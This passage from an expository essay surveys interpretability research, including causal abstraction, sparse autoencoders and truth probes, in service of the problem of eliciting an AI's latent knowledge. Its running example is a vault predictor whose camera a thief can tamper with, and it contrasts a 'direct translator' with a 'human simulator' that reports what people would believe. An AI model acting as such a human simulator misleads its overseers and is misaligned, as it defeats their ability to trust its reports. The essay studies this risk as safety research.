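After the swap, the algorithm gives 7 + 3 = 10, and so does the network. Swapping only h₁ would have given 9.6, and swapping only h₂ would have given 4.4.

The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds y and z first. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activity in the network's middle layer, although y + z is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No map from that activity to y + z can give both values, so this algorithm fails at that layer.

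In a real network, nobody knows φ in advance. Researchers usually find it with distributed alignment search, which trains φ so that as many swaps as possible give the right output. They then test φ on new pairs of inputs.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this test is empty if φ can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

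- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list, as with all possible texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
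- The network performs the task correctly.

The adding network could rule out an algorithm because it gives some different inputs the same activity.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table. In every new coordinate, each pattern of activity that can arise gets a different code number. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the whole input and determines the value of any variable, whether or not the network computes that variable. A swap might combine the code for input 17 in one coordinate with the code for input 4 in the others. No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ can convert it back into any unused pattern of activity, and the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Such a pattern always exists, because uncountably many patterns lead to each output and the inputs use only countably many.

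The map therefore contains all of the algorithm's computation, much as Newman's construction defines whatever relation is needed. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they also ran experiments.

In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers. It had to decide whether the first two groups were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers were the same. The trained network was right more than 99 percent of the time. With linear maps, like the one for the adding network, algorithms that compute these equalities matched the third layer much worse than the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A non-linear map also reached over 80 percent accuracy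 on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

One algorithm, which copied the first group of numbers, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small to memorize that many.

The other main experiment used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana gets it. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes with 100 percent accuracy before any training. After training, it still matched the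 two smaller models, though less accurately, despite their failure to learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the network can do the task.

The untrained models' success depended on familiar names. When the researchers tested the largest model with names absent from the map's training data, they found no working map for the untrained version. For the trained version, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked fairly well.

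### What a linear map can and cannot rule out

The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, because they can't assign code numbers freely. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task, whereas the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this preference formally. They face a dilemma because linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find a match for almost anything.

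The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues give the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, as an example of non-linear storage. The example is not decisive, because a linear map could still pick out the plane that contains the circle.

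Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No later part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one diagonal coordinate. Replacing the man's value on this coordinate with the woman's then also pushes the verb towards the plural, so the model continues sentences like "The woman next to the counter" as if gender determined the verb.

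This example would fail a test that included sentences without swaps, because the unaltered model writes "is" after either subject. The neurons in it are invented, but the researchers also found such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These features fail Williams's condition that a correspondence counts as a representation only if the system exploits it. In the vault example, a parasite feature might be a variable that registers diamonds but plays no part in the AI's predictions, so training would not have corrected it if it was wrong in unusual cases.

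### Matching concepts by their relations alone

Cognitive scientists had already asked whether relations within a conceptual system could be enough for translation. In 2002 Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky described a program that matched concepts between two systems using only the similarities among concepts within each system. It worked in simulations, and it worked much better when given some outside information about which concepts matched. In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love found that conceptual systems learned from text and from images become easier to match as they include more concepts.

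How well structural matching works depends on the pattern of similarities. Suppose each of two systems has four concepts, drawn as points, with more similar concepts closer together. If the six distances between the points are all different, at most one of the 24 ways to pair the concepts preserves them. If the points form a square in both systems, eight pairings preserve the distances. The method therefore needs the two systems to have nearly the same irregular shape.

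*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied structural matching to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. A model gives similar texts similar embeddings, but two models may give the same text completely different numbers. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

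For each pair of models, vec2vec usually trained on a million embeddings from one model and a million from the other, made from different texts. Small networks convert both sets into a shared space and back out again. The training has four aims:

- Another network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original.
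- Converting an embedding into the shared space and back to its own model's space should also return the original.
- Translation should preserve how similar the embeddings are to one another.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether the nearest of up to 8,192 candidates was the other model's embedding of the same text. The first three rows below are for text models with different architectures, and the last is for translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

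| Test material | Share of correct matches |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, with CLIP | 0–72% |

Standard matching methods scored close to zero on the first of these tests, even though they used both models' embeddings of the same texts. The translated embeddings also kept some of the original texts' content. For certain pairs of models, the researchers could use them to recover information about as many as 80 percent of the emails in a small sample of company emails.

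The method is fragile. In one comparison, 14 of 15 training runs succeeded for related models, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, and someone with no matching pairs would need another way to recognize a good run. When they cut one model's training set from a million embeddings to 50,000, accuracy fell from 92 percent to 81 percent, and with 10,000 it fell to 1 percent. For the same pair of models, dropping either the round-trip requirement or the requirement to preserve similarities reduced accuracy from 91 percent to zero.

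Later work suggests that simple maps are often enough. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the idea to brain scans of people looking at natural images. It learns a separate set of embeddings for each person, then translates between these sets using only rotations, without information about which scans came from the same image.

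*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for rotations. It studies networks trained to give similar representations to two views of the same thing. It proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data reach the same solution, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data describe one world and the training pairs connect the same states of that world. If each pair instead consists of two corrupted copies of one observation, the network learns a representation specific to its own kind of data.

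This supports the hope that good models converge, but people and a predictor trained on camera footage would have to group the same situations together, which is a demanding condition. The poor results with medical records and CLIP also suggest that a translation learned in one area may not carry over to another.

### Many explanations of one network

Even when a match succeeds, others may succeed equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately whether each input is true without the other.

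The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations of its neurons as steps in a logical formula. The researchers then started from algorithms and used swaps to look for them in the network. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

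Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was not statistically significant beyond four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

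These tasks are extreme, because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added. With so few cases, many different explanations never get a chance to disagree. More recent studies have looked at realistic models:

- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that could produce the same answer were common when a model was unsure of its answer, but less common when it was confident.
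- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how researchers search for circuits. Different choices led to different circuits, and these were not interchangeable in what they did.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. That is enough for translation too, as with the burglar alarm and its backup state, provided that the explanations still agree when the theft happens. Two explanations that fit all the tests so far may disagree in that case.

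A researcher who wanted to monitor the diamond variable continuously would also need to know where the network represents it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same network and the same algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Finding the location also requires dividing the network into separate parts and assigning each variable its own part.

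### Which restrictions deserve trust

The restriction with the best independent support is that a map must work on cases unlike those used to find it. Researchers can check this without assuming anything about how networks store information. In the Pythia experiment, the non-linear map fitted both the trained and untrained models perfectly, but its results on new names differed between the two. Searching for the same map in an untrained copy of the network is also a useful check, because if the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

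The case for linear maps is weaker, though it no longer rests only on convenience. The results on embeddings and brain scans, and the theorem about rotations, support it from outside the debate over causal abstraction. But they concern maps between two learned systems of the same general kind. The owner needs a map from a network to human concepts, and a rotation between two people's brain scans doesn't show that one exists. Parasite features also show that a linear map can pass the swap test while joining unrelated parts of a network.

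Matching by similarity has a different weakness in that it needs large, closely similar systems on both sides. Nobody has a million examples of the owner's concepts in a form a program could compare with the AI's. A few reliable matches might help more, as they did in Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations and as Newman's argument would lead us to expect.

In the vault example, a researcher could require that the map for "diamond" be linear, work for rooms and objects that were not used to find it, and not appear in an untrained copy of the predictor. The researcher could also require that disturbing the variable change the predictor's forecasts. These requirements would rule out most coincidences, but they would rule out the picture variable only if the tests included a tampered camera and the researcher knew what was in the room.

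## Whether trained networks hold one counterpart per concept

Even when a map for "diamond" passes every test, we may not know whether it reads one variable or combines several. This matters if the network resembles the AI with separate variables for jadeite and nephrite, because a map built from samples of one mineral would miss the other. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have a tool that lists candidate variables, which they can use to check how many correspond to a given concept.

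### Breaking activity into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of one layer of the network they want to understand. It rewrites each pattern of activity x as a sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b,

where b is a constant. Each direction d, together with the rule that computes its coefficient f, is a feature, and the whole list is the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. For the language model GPT-2 small, which represents each word or word fragment with 768 numbers per layer, researchers have trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes or limits the use of many features at once, so only a few dozen are active at a time. Researchers then look at what activates a feature and work out what it might stand for.

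"Diamond" would have a single counterpart in a network if one feature were active exactly when a diamond was present, and if every new sparse autoencoder trained on that network learned the same feature.

### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting needn't cause trouble if the pieces are easy to find. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one feature for words that start with "l" and another for words that start with "L". Using both features detects the letter much better than using either one alone.

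Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome pattern, which they named absorption. One feature in a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but keeping the feature's "starts with S" component and switching off the rest made little difference. The SAE had apparently moved part of the general feature into the specific one.

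The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, so its activity for "short" is their sum. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two coefficients of 1. An SAE with a single feature along the sum needs one coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but a penalty that adds up the coefficients is lower for the merged feature.

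Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it absorbed one feature into another that never occurred without it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition: an SAE stably recovers features when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. "Short" violates this condition because the word always starts with S.

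Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. If the diamond in the vault were famous enough to have its own feature, that feature might activate in place of the general "diamond" feature. An owner who read only the general feature would then wrongly think that someone had stolen the diamond.

### Dictionaries that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would be definitive. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its features don't divide into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved features between dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, and adding such features usually made the smaller dictionary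 more accurate. The smaller dictionary had no feature for the phrase "make sure", for example.

The larger dictionaries were more complete, but their features were often compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary, and it approximated each one with about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and a few others. This breakdown is partial, because the basic directions accounted for only 55 percent of the variation. Sparsity again encourages compounds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can cover them with six features, but a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has one feature for each of the nine combinations, the blue square activates only one.

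In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of them, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some were quite clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

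The network was the same in every run, so the way it divides up the world can't have changed. But the disagreement might still reveal something about the network if its activity can be described equally well in several ways.

### Which features recur

Later work suggests that it often does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. About half the features in a dictionary were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in almost none. Removing some of the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to punctuation or fragments of words. In an older type of SAE, less than 1 percent of features were unstable, but it reconstructed the layer's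 activity less accurately.

The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, but together they covered nearly the same region of the network's activity. Two surveyors could similarly describe one field using different axes, north and east for one and northeast and northwest for the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always agreed on the other 80, but the features they found for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

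Some concepts may correspond to a whole region of a network's activation space rather than a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and that its representations of temperature also vary smoothly. When they gradually moved the activity for "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly too. "Day of the week" therefore seems to have one counterpart in this model, which is the loop. An SAE tends to cover such a shape with many features that each respond to part of it, and there are many equally good ways to divide it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an SAE must split a concept to reconstruct it accurately if the concept takes up more dimensions than the number of features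 allowed to be active.

The strongest evidence that many concepts have a single, stable direction comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which studied two text-embedding models using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features.

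Splitting also sometimes reversed. As the dictionaries grew, their best feature for words starting with "a" got worse and then improved. The largest dictionaries contained both general and specific features, such as ones for food, potatoes and hash browns. The decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest did, so too tight a limit on active features probably caused it. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption. But their largest dictionaries for Gemma were half the size of Peng and colleagues' largest, and Gemma is a different sort of model, so the disagreement is unresolved.

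According to Peng and colleagues' theory, an SAE recovers the most common features first and reaches rarer ones as it grows. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and gave each SAE a dictionary large enough for all of them. Three of four popular types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Yet every type accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which could easily be mistaken for success. This is a problem for the owner of the vault, because thefts and camera tampering are rare in ordinary footage and an SAE might miss them.

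### The clock and the pizza

The comparisons so far have been between descriptions of one network. A separate question is whether different networks solve the same task with the same internal variables. Researchers have studied this most closely for modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after 10 is 1.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some similar networks instead take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through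 the centre, so the network has to identify which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock, whatever their sum.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. In one network, the strength of the correct answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza method predicts. When they isolated each circle in that network, a formula for the pizza method accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its outputs, and a formula for the clock method accounted for 75 percent. This looked like clear evidence that networks can learn the same task in quite different ways.

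Two later papers dispute this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one abstract method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the groups leaves only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

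Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one thought to use the clock method and the other the pizza method. They grouped all the neurons that shared a circle, and in both networks the group's activity formed the same flat disc, as the pizza method requires. They concluded that the clock method is possible but does not arise naturally in such networks. Some variety remains, since networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead.

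The apparent difference in method thus came largely from how researchers had described the networks. But even a single network spreads the sum across several circles that space the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it answered 32.8 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. A researcher who found only one circle would have found a real counterpart of the sum but missed part of what the network relied on.

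### The network or the instrument

When one human concept corresponds to several features, the network may divide the world differently from us, with variables for jadeite and nephrite but none for jade. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a dictionary can differ from the features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. Alternatively, the network may have a single variable that the SAE splits into several features.

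A more radical view is that the features aren't real. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. They compare the field to early research on IQ. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis to condense the correlations among test scores into one quantity, then took that quantity to be a real thing called intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis can extract a factor from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues give the example of data about oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

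The usual ways of checking SAEs are vulnerable to this charge. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as normal SAEs on how easy their features were to interpret (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features (0.73 against 0.72). Gerasimov and colleagues also found that SAEs can produce plausible-looking features from a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. So a clear label is weak evidence that a feature is real, and even a successful edit should be compared with what random features can achieve.

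Recurrence is harder to explain away, because the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply in the untrained GPT-2. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with principal component analysis, which is closely related to the method that Gould criticized. Principal component directions matched across collections of text at a median rate of 1 percent, whereas SAE features matched at least 26 percent of the time. Weatherby and colleagues are therefore right to distrust many individual features, but their criticism doesn't apply to those that recur. Even recurring features may reflect regularities in the text rather than variables that the network uses.

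A researcher can find out whether the network or the SAE has split a concept by training a probe on examples of one piece and testing it on the other. Suppose an SAE has one feature for jadeite and another for nephrite. The three numbers in the table measure a network's activity along a possible jade direction, a jadeite direction and a nephrite direction. Other stones produce (0, 0, 0).

| | Jadeite | Nephrite |
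|---|---|---|
| Network with a jade variable | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Network without one | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

A probe trained on both minerals will succeed in either network, because it can add the last two numbers. But if the researcher trains it only to distinguish jadeite from other stones, it will learn the direction (1, 1, 0) in the network with a jade variable. The probe scores a stone by multiplying each of the stone's numbers by the matching number in that direction and adding the results, so jadeite scores 2 and nephrite scores 1. In the other network, a probe trained the same way gives nephrite a score of 0.

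A positive score for nephrite could also mean that the probe has learned "green stone", so the researcher should check that emeralds score close to zero. The researcher should then remove the shared direction from the network's activity and check whether its predictions about both minerals get worse, by more than when a random direction is removed. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" comes close to this test and suggests that the SAE, rather than Gemma, had split the concept. The result is not quite conclusive, because the words used to train their probe may have included other forms of "short".

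If nephrite scores zero, the network probably has no jade variable, at least not a linear one in that layer. A translator can still answer questions about jade by reading both features, but someone will have to supply samples of both minerals.

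## Identities, correlations and questions about new situations

Labelled samples can show how people apply a concept to familiar cases, but the owner of the vault most needs answers about plans unlike any of the samples. Whether a map learned from known cases still holds for those plans depends on the kind of link it captures. Philosophers have debated a version of this question since the 1970s, asking whether bridge laws state identities or only correlations.

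### Two ways to read a bridge law

Nagel allowed bridge laws that state only that two properties always occur together. Robert Causey objected in 1972 that such a law leaves unexplained why they do. Suppose chemists had found only that water and H₂O are always in the same places. People would want to know why, and adding the correlation to chemistry as a premise wouldn't tell them. If water *is* H₂O, there is only one substance and so no correlation to explain, though people can still ask for evidence of the identity.

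Kim made a similar complaint about theories of the mind. A full list of correlations between mental states and brain states could satisfy Nagel's conditions for reduction, but a dualist, who thinks the mind isn't physical, could accept every item on it.

Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a true identity of this kind also holds in every possible case. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, and if a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of a is true of b. Since a is necessarily identical to a, b is necessarily identical to a. The argument requires names that pick out the same thing in every possible situation. Kripke thought "water" is such a name but "the liquid in the bath" is not, since the liquid in the bath may be H₂O today and something else tomorrow. Someone who tries to imagine water that isn't H₂O is imagining a different liquid that looks like water.

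A map based on identities would be ideal for the owner of the vault. If being a diamond is the same as being carbon with a certain crystal structure, no plan can produce one without the other. But the owner can't tell an identity from a reliable correlation by watching the two properties occur together. Scientists accept that water is H₂O because the identity fits into a theory that explains many other things.

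An identity would also make only part of the translation from the network to the answer reliable. Even if diamonds are identical to certain lumps of carbon, a researcher still has to find out whether a variable in the network represents the lump or the picture.

### Fever and the thermometer

A fever is a high body temperature that occurs because the brain has raised the body's target temperature. In heatstroke the body overheats although its target is normal, so drugs that lower the target don't help. A high thermometer reading doesn't guarantee even a high body temperature, because a healthy child can produce one by dipping the thermometer in hot tea.

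| Patient | Raised target (fever) | High body temperature | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | yes | yes | yes |
| Healthy | no | no | no |
| Heatstroke | no | yes | yes |
| Healthy, thermometer dipped in tea | no | no | yes |

If a clinic sees only flu patients and healthy people, the three columns can agree in thousands of records. A program trained on those records to report fever could have learned any of the three, but it probably learned the temperature reading, because that is already on the chart. If so, it will start making mistakes in the first heatwave, when heat can raise a patient's temperature without causing a fever.

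As with the gas law, if we know why the correlation holds, we can also tell when it will fail. Someone who knows that the reading depends on whatever last heated the thermometer can predict that the tea will break the correlation, but a program with only the records can't.

### What a set of examples leaves open

Suppose the owner has labelled ten thousand nights, but twenty kinds of situation remain unlabelled. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign "yes" or "no" to those twenty kinds, and all of them fit the existing labels equally well.

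By itself this argument proves too much, because it would also show that no program can learn to tell cats from dogs. Programs do learn this, partly because training tends to favour simple rules. So the owner needs to know whether the intended map is simpler than its rivals.

Christiano feared that it isn't. The rival he had in mind is an indirect map,

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

which takes a state of the AI's model, works out what footage that state would produce, and returns what a person would believe after seeing the footage. Specifying c\* requires only the two world models and what each implies about footage. The intended map c also needs an account of how particles make up diamonds, thieves and cameras, which could be very long. Christiano was not very confident in this comparison, and c might turn out to be simple, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest. The Alignment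 Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, uses the name "direct translator" for a question-answerer that applies c and "human simulator" for one that predicts what a person would say.

### Could a method guarantee its own extrapolation?

One argument tries to show that no automatic method could safely extend a concept from a limited set of easy cases. It starts by supposing that such a method exists and has two guarantees:

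- **Safety:** the translator it produces never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" too often.
- **Generalization:** the translator correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The method also needs a predictor that does useful computation, meaning that some simple function of its internal activity would satisfy both guarantees.

Given all this, the new "yes" answers are certain to be correct, so the owner could add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. An ensemble that answers "yes" whenever any of its translators does is still safe. If the owner can always find a useful predictor, the process can stop only when the ensemble answers every case correctly.

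That seems implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases can depend on what people value. A planned surgery might reverse a dog's whole body from left to right, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't live on food whose molecules have the usual handedness. Reversing a diamond in the same way would change nothing its owner cares about. To treat these cases differently, a method would need information about human values, but the easy cases contained only factual questions. Proponents of the argument infer that no method could have both guarantees, though they have not proved this.

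The argument depends mainly on the assumption that a useful predictor can always be found, which is doubtful. Even if every round succeeds, the process may never reach the interesting cases. For example, if each round only teaches the system to handle recordings with one more blank second at the end, it could improve forever without answering a question about a tampered camera.

Perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round independently has a 99.9 percent chance of adding no errors, the chance that a thousand rounds add none is about 37 percent. The owner could require several translators to agree before accepting a new case, but the translators might all rely on the same misleading camera.

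The argument also assumes that the question has a true answer in every case. A translator could reply "unclear" about the reversed dog, and a cautious owner could choose among the plans that get a clear "yes". This reply is reasonable, but the translator would still have to recognize the unclear cases, and to someone who had never heard of molecular handedness, the reversed dog would look like a plain success.

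Repeating the method can't create information, so whatever makes its answers right in distant cases must already be in the first examples or in the method's assumptions. A guarantee about new situations needs a premise about how the concept extends to them, and more labels of the familiar kind won't supply it.

### A map that respects changes

Christiano looked for such a premise in how the two models respond to changes. Let t be a change described in ordinary language, such as "the camera turns a little to the left". Let f(t, s) be the result of making that change to a state of the human model, and f′(t, s′) the result of making it to a state of the AI's model. The map should then satisfy

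c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Changing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then changing, just as predicting and translating could be done in either order for the flask of gas.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and let t be "someone takes down anything that blocks the camera".

| | Intended map c | Indirect map c\* |
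|---|---|---|
| Translation of the AI's state | diamond gone, picture in front of the camera | diamond on the pedestal |
| Translate, then make the change | empty pedestal | diamond on the pedestal |
| Make the change, then translate | empty pedestal | empty pedestal |

The last two rows agree for c but not for c\*, so the condition would expose the indirect map.

Christiano couldn't turn this into a working method because nobody knows f′. A person can say what happens in the human model when someone takes down a picture, but not which change to the AI's internal state corresponds to that. If training has to learn f′ as well as the map, it can produce an f′ that lets c\* pass the test. For example, f′ could replace the state in which the thief has the diamond with one in which the diamond is on the pedestal. The footage would then show a diamond before and after the change. As in Newman's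 construction, nothing requires the relation to be the one people had in mind. This difficulty doesn't arise with the flask because physicists already know how molecules move.

The owner can obtain f′ for some changes. The vault's predictor takes planned actions as input, so if one of the vault's own machines can move the picture, the owner can add that action to the plan and run the predictor to get the result. This would catch only the deceptions that some available action could expose.

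Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed several related conditions. One was that a translator's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and never appears in the footage. A human simulator would report every theft until that last one, then report that all is well, while a direct translator's answers would hardly change. Using this difference requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the amount of change inside the network can be a poor one. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but can describe a very different world.

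Another proposal was to edit the predictor's state until the translator changed one answer, rerun the rest of the computation, and check whether the translator's other answers were still plausible. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a translator that checks one fixed part of the predictor for signs of editing. When it finds any, it treats the edit as a code for an imaginary situation and predicts what a person would say about that situation.

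These counterexamples show what could go wrong, but they typically assume that human simulation is much simpler than direct translation. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce anything so contrived. Experiments on language models give some idea of how often less contrived correlates cause problems.

### Probes for truth

Researchers have tried to find a direction in a language model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues did this without any labels. Their method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one and aren't both near a half. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives the statement and p⁻ the probability it gives the negation, training minimizes the average of

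[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Truth satisfies this condition, but so do many other features. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible training loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. When they added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana", to the end of each example, the method often detected which word had been added instead of the answer. The same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that both this method and probes trained with labels failed when sentences were changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not".

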